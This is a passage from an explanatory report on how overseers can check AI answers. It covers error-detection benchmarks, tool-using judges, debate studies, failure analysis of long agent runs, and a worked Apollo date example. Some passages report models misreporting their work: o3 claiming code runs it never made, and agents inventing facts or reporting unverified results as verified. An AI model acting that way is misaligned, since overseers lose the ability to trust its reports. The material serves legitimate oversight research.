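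A year later, *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) found the reverse. It introduced DeltaBench, a set of 1,236 long chains of thought from three early reasoning models. The errors were the models' own, and people with graduate degrees marked the faulty sections. Other models then tried to find those sections and were scored by F1, which is high only if a checker finds most of the faulty sections and raises few false alarms.

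Of the five most common error types, most checkers were best at finding calculation errors and worst at finding strategy errors. DeepSeek-V3, for example, had an F1 of 36% on calculation errors and 23% on strategy errors. The best checker overall, GPT-4 Turbo, had an F1 of only 40.8%. On average, it found 57% of the faulty sections, and only 37% of the sections it flagged were faulty.

The two studies used different solutions, models and scores, so the reversal doesn't prove that models became better at checking arithmetic. The method errors that GPT-4 inserted into short problems may also have been easier to spot than real strategy errors in reasoning that averaged about 4,400 tokens. Neither result supports a general rule about which kind of error a model will catch.

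DeltaBench also gives a reason to check a model's reasoning with a different model. DeepSeek-R1 scored 36% lower when checking its own reasoning than when checking other models' reasoning.

*MMErroR* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 1,997 short chains of reasoning about images. GPT-5 had inserted one error into each chain, and experts had confirmed its type. The models had to classify the error as a misread image, wrong knowledge, a misunderstood question or faulty reasoning. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, named the right type 66.65% of the time when told there was an error, and 61.39% when it could also answer that there was none. Human experts scored between 76% and 90%.

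These scores are less impressive than they look. Because 44% of the chains contained wrong knowledge, a checker that always answered "wrong knowledge" would have beaten three of the twelve models. The benchmark also counts arithmetic slips and faulty logic as the same type, so an overseer couldn't tell even from a correct label whether to use a calculator. And the test doesn't measure false alarms, because every chain contained an error.

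Correctly labeling the type of error helps a model fix its answer. On a sample of 200 questions, GPT-5.2 answered 80.0% correctly by itself and 80.5% when it saw the faulty reasoning. Marking the faulty step raised this to 82.0%, and naming the type of error raised it to 89.5%. But the researchers supplied the correct type, which an overseer usually has to guess. The models also tended to diagnose errors best on questions where they needed the least help. GPT-5.2 answered 87.0% of questions correctly where it had diagnosed the error correctly, and 71.5% where it had misdiagnosed it.

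### When a checker's knowledge doesn't help

A model may have the knowledge to spot a flaw and fail to use it. *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning* (Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues, 2026) tested four older models on 1,000 science questions with a fatal flaw, such as a false premise or a contradiction. GPT-4 recognized the flaw 88.1% of the time when asked whether the question had a problem, but only 34.9% when simply asked to answer. For Qwen2.5-72B, the figures were 95.0% and 10.8%.

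The researchers read 646 cases in which GPT-4 had recognized a flaw when asked but answered the question anyway. In about 35% of them, it did the arithmetic without checking whether the situation was possible. In one question, a combined deck has 543 club cards, Jake has 561 of them in hand and returns 111, and GPT-4 has to work out how many are in the deck. It calculated 543 − 561 + 111 = 93. Recalculating would give the same answer, but Jake can't have taken 561 club cards from a deck with only 543. An overseer should therefore check that a question makes sense before recalculating the answer.

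The high scores for recognizing flaws need some caution, because every question in the test was flawed and a model that objected to everything would have scored 100%. Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, show that a model can object too often. They took 4,618 definitions from an international standard and made a false version of each by removing a phrase or replacing some words. GPT-5.2, with reasoning switched on, rejected 96.1% of the false definitions but also 66.8% of the correct ones. If one definition in ten were false, only about 14% of its rejections would be justified.

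Claude Opus 4.6 was more lenient. It accepted 74.6% of the correct definitions but rejected only 63.0% of the false ones. In a sample of 50 false definitions that it accepted, it had identified the problem in 62%.

The models missed some errors because they knew the subject well. In computing, "standby redundancy" means keeping spare parts inactive until a primary part fails. The false definition didn't mention the primary part. GPT-5.2 added it in its own explanation and then accepted the incomplete definition. Opus 4.6 did the same with "demand paging", which means moving data into main memory only when a program needs it. The false definition left out main memory, which the model added in its explanation.

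This problem arose in a minority of cases. There were only 78 in which both reasoning models accepted a false definition that at least one model without reasoning rejected. Some of the shortened definitions might also satisfy most readers. But a model checking facts could make the same mistake. For example, it might use the correct Apollo 17 landing date from memory and fail to detect that the solution gives a different one. Asking it to copy out the solution's date before judging it might help, although Ejaz and colleagues didn't test such a safeguard.

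### Judges with search and code

An overseer can also give a checker tools, so that it relies less on its own knowledge and arithmetic. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this for models choosing the better of two answers. The system first decides which tools suit the answers. It can check individual facts with a web search, run code, or use code to check mathematics. A model then reads the results and makes the final choice. If no tool seems useful, the system uses the ordinary judge's choice.

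| Task and judge | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers, GPT-4o with a simple prompt | 63% | 81% |
| Long factual answers, GPT-4o with a detailed prompt | 78% | 80% |
| Competition programming, GPT-3.5 | 31% | 71% |
| Competition programming, GPT-4o with a detailed prompt | 38% | 72% |

Running the code helped the judges most. Without tools, they chose the correct program less than half the time. The wrong programs came from GPT-4, and the researchers suggest that the judges may have preferred writing similar to their own. A program that fails when it runs gives the judge evidence that doesn't depend on style.

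Search helped much less once the judge had good instructions. The detailed prompt, which among other things asked the judge to write its own answer first, raised accuracy on factual answers from 63% to 78% without search. Adding search then raised it by only two percentage points. An overseer should therefore try better instructions before adding search.

The results for mathematics were mixed. The tools consistently helped on easier problems. On 116 GSM8K problems that GPT-4o had failed, the judges with tools chose the correct solution only about 56% of the time, and GPT-4o with the detailed prompt and no tools did better than any of them. Many of these failures were probably method errors, which a check of the arithmetic would miss.

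Tools also lowered accuracy by up to 9% on simple programming tasks, where the better judges were already right more than 97% of the time. To investigate smaller losses on general tasks, the researchers read 30 of the system's mistakes. In nine, the system had chosen the wrong tool, for example by checking facts when the better answer was a refusal on safety grounds. In 18 of the 30, the judge was wrong both with and without tools.

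All these judges used models from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 era, so the percentages are out of date. Newer models may choose tools better, but they still have to choose one before they know what is wrong.

### Does the overseer lack information or ability?

Research on debate helps separate an overseer who lacks a fact from one who can't work out the answer. In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge chooses between them. In the usual comparison, called consultancy, a single model argues for one answer and replies to the judge's questions. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested both formats with models as judges. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), judges in their experiments and two related studies were more accurate with a debate than with a consultant who had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

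Some of Kenton's experiments used QuALITY, a reading test. The debaters could read the passage and support their claims with verified quotations, while the judge had to rely on what they quoted. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) points out that the results were mixed when the judge had the same information as the debaters. A quotation can fill a gap in a judge's knowledge, but a judge that can't do a calculation may not be able to tell which debater did it correctly.

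Later studies have examined judges that lack ability. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* kept the same debater and varied the judge, so its main result, the difference described in its title, came from the judges.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) used code and logic tasks that a program could mark. One model proposed an answer, another criticized it, and a weaker model judged. Debate improved on consultancy only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. Debate had no effect in two combinations of models, where the critic was no better than the judge and the judge checked far less of the work once a critic was involved. A single criticism gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

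The best format may also depend on how strong the judge is. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two models work through their disagreement step by step instead of debating it. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest judge's accuracy by 6.3% on average but lowered the accuracy of two stronger judges by 3.7% and 2.8%. These figures come from one pair of models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.

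The most useful help for an overseer who lacks a date is a quotation from a source they can open. An overseer who can't easily redo a long calculation benefits more from a specific objection, such as "the count omits 29 February 1972", because checking that one claim takes much less skill than repeating the whole count. But an objection helps only if the overseer checks it, since a critic can also be wrong.

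### Finding the error in a long agent run

When an agent works through many steps, an overseer also has to find where the error began. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected more than 3,100 runs by agents that used websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. As tasks became longer, planning and memory failures became dominant, such as putting steps in the wrong order or forgetting a restriction from the instructions. A calculator or a search for a fact often wouldn't help with these failures.

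*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs in more detail. Most involved teams of agents answering questions. Claude read each run in full and recorded where the first error that led to the failure occurred, what kind it was, and whether anything in the run contradicted it.

The most common error, in 42% of the runs, was a wrong decision made with adequate information, which is closest to a method error. In another 26%, an agent invented something, such as a fact, a search result or a check it hadn't done. In 11%, it misread or ignored something it had observed. The categories don't separate missing facts from faulty calculations. Some agents may have invented a value they needed because they didn't know the real one.

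In the 88 runs where the researchers could measure timing by step, the typical error entered 18% of the way through, and the typical gap between the error and the visible failure was 67% of the run. An overseer who examined only the last few steps would therefore often miss the cause.

In 68 of the 95 runs, evidence contradicting the error was available before the run failed. The agents acted on this evidence in only seven runs, never mentioned it in 41, and acknowledged it but carried on in 19. One agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

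An agent or tool raised a warning in 29 runs, but no response completely removed the error. The agents typically changed their next action but kept the underlying mistaken belief.

For each run, Claude also judged which checks could have caught the error. The table shows how often each check could have done so and how often it was the most direct.

| Check | Could have caught the error | Most direct check |
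|---|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads the unused evidence | 74% | 11 runs |
| A fixed statement of the task and its limits | 67% | 17 runs |
| Checking beliefs against the environment before acting | 43% | 17 runs |
| A rule for ending runs that make no progress | 40% | 14 runs |
| A source for every stored fact | 38% | 20 runs |
| Tests of the result | 21% | 8 runs |

An independent judge could have caught the most errors, but requiring a source for every fact was most often the direct remedy, mainly because it would have stopped the agent from inventing facts. Returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56 runs, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, so the agent would probably have repeated the error.

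The researchers didn't rerun the agents with any of these checks, so the percentages are Claude's judgments about what would have worked. No person labeled the same runs under the same rules, but as a partial check, the researchers compared Claude's starting points with the decisive steps that people had marked earlier. The two were within one step of each other in 59% of the 88 runs. The 74% for the independent judge also depends on the judge reading and using evidence that the agents ignored, and the studies of judges and debate show that it may not.

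### Why the tool log matters more than the model's account

A log of tool calls records each call a model made and what the tool returned, while the model's own account may describe work that never happened. In 2025, the research organization Transluce reported that o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, described running code that it had no means of running. Someone who read only the answer might have trusted the result because it seemed to come from a program, but the log would have contained no such call.

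An overseer should read the inputs and outputs in the log as well as check that a tool call took place. In some of the runs Wang and colleagues studied, an agent gave a tool a placeholder, such as "path_to_local_copy", instead of a real file location, and the tool still reported success.

An overseer can also learn from the complete log that no agent was responsible for an answer. Wang and colleagues examined the records of 58 runs of one system and found that 26 had crashed when a content filter blocked a request from the agent in charge. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The original labelers blamed a different agent for 21 of the 25 failures. Giving that agent a better search tool or calculator wouldn't have prevented the crash.

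A log can't show what a model did without tools, and the model's written reasoning may not show it either. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. An overseer can still ask for the facts behind an answer and recalculate from them.

### Checking the Apollo answer step by step

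Suppose the model that answered 1,239 to the question about the Apollo landings also gives the dates it used. An overseer can find the cause of the error in five steps.

1. Decide what the question means. Here, it asks for the number of days between two calendar dates.
2. Look up both landing dates without using the model's dates as search terms. A search for "Apollo 17, 10 December 1972" will find pages that mention that date, whether or not it was the landing date. The correct dates are 20 July 1969 and 11 December 1972.
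3. Calculate the interval from those dates with a program. The result, T, is 1,240.
4. Calculate the interval again from the model's own dates. Call this result M.
5. Compare both results with the model's answer, A.

The third step takes one short calculation with Python's date library:

```
from datetime import date
(date(1972, 12, 11) - date(1969, 7, 20)).days
```

The total error is then the sum of two parts:

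A − T = (A − M) + (M − T)

The first part, A − M, is the error in the model's calculation, and the second, M − T, is the error from its dates. The table applies this split to four possible answers, all with the right date for Apollo 11.

| Model's date for Apollo 17 | Leap day | Answer (A) | From the model's dates (M) | Calculation error (A − M) | Date error (M − T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 December | Counted | 1,239 | 1,239 | 0 | −1 |
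| 11 December | Skipped | 1,239 | 1,240 | −1 | 0 |
| 10 December | Skipped | 1,238 | 1,239 | −1 | −1 |
| 12 December | Skipped | 1,240 | 1,241 | −1 | +1 |

The first two answers are the same, but the comparison shows that one needs a correct date and the other a correct calculation. It also reveals both errors in the last row, where the model reached the right answer by accident. An overseer who compared only A with T would have approved that answer.

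If a model used the right dates but answered 1,239, it may have skipped the leap day or counted only complete 24-hour periods. To find out which, the overseer can look for landing times in the model's working, or ask again and specify calendar dates. If the answer becomes 1,240, the model probably misread the question the first time.

Each check has a cost and a blind spot.

| Check | Cost | What it can miss |
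|---|---|---|
| Decide what the question means | A moment's thought, or a question to the person who asked | A reading that the overseer hasn't considered |
| Look up the dates | One or two searches, and time to read the pages | A mistake in the source, or the date of another event, such as Apollo 17's arrival in lunar orbit |
| Calculate from the correct dates | One short program | A wrong date or a misread question, because the program counts correctly from any dates |
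| Calculate from the model's dates | One more run of the program | Dates that the model wrote down but didn't use |
| Read the tool log | Reading time, but no new calls | Anything the model did without a tool |
| Ask for the landing date again in different words | Several more model calls | A stored date that no wording brings out, or a lucky guess that looks like knowledge |

An overseer who only needs the right number can stop after the third step, because the correct dates and the program give 1,240 without the model. The fourth and fifth steps help the overseer decide whether to trust the model's dates or its arithmetic next time. Asking for the date again helps distinguish a knowledge error from a recall failure, a distinction that matters mainly to the model's developer.
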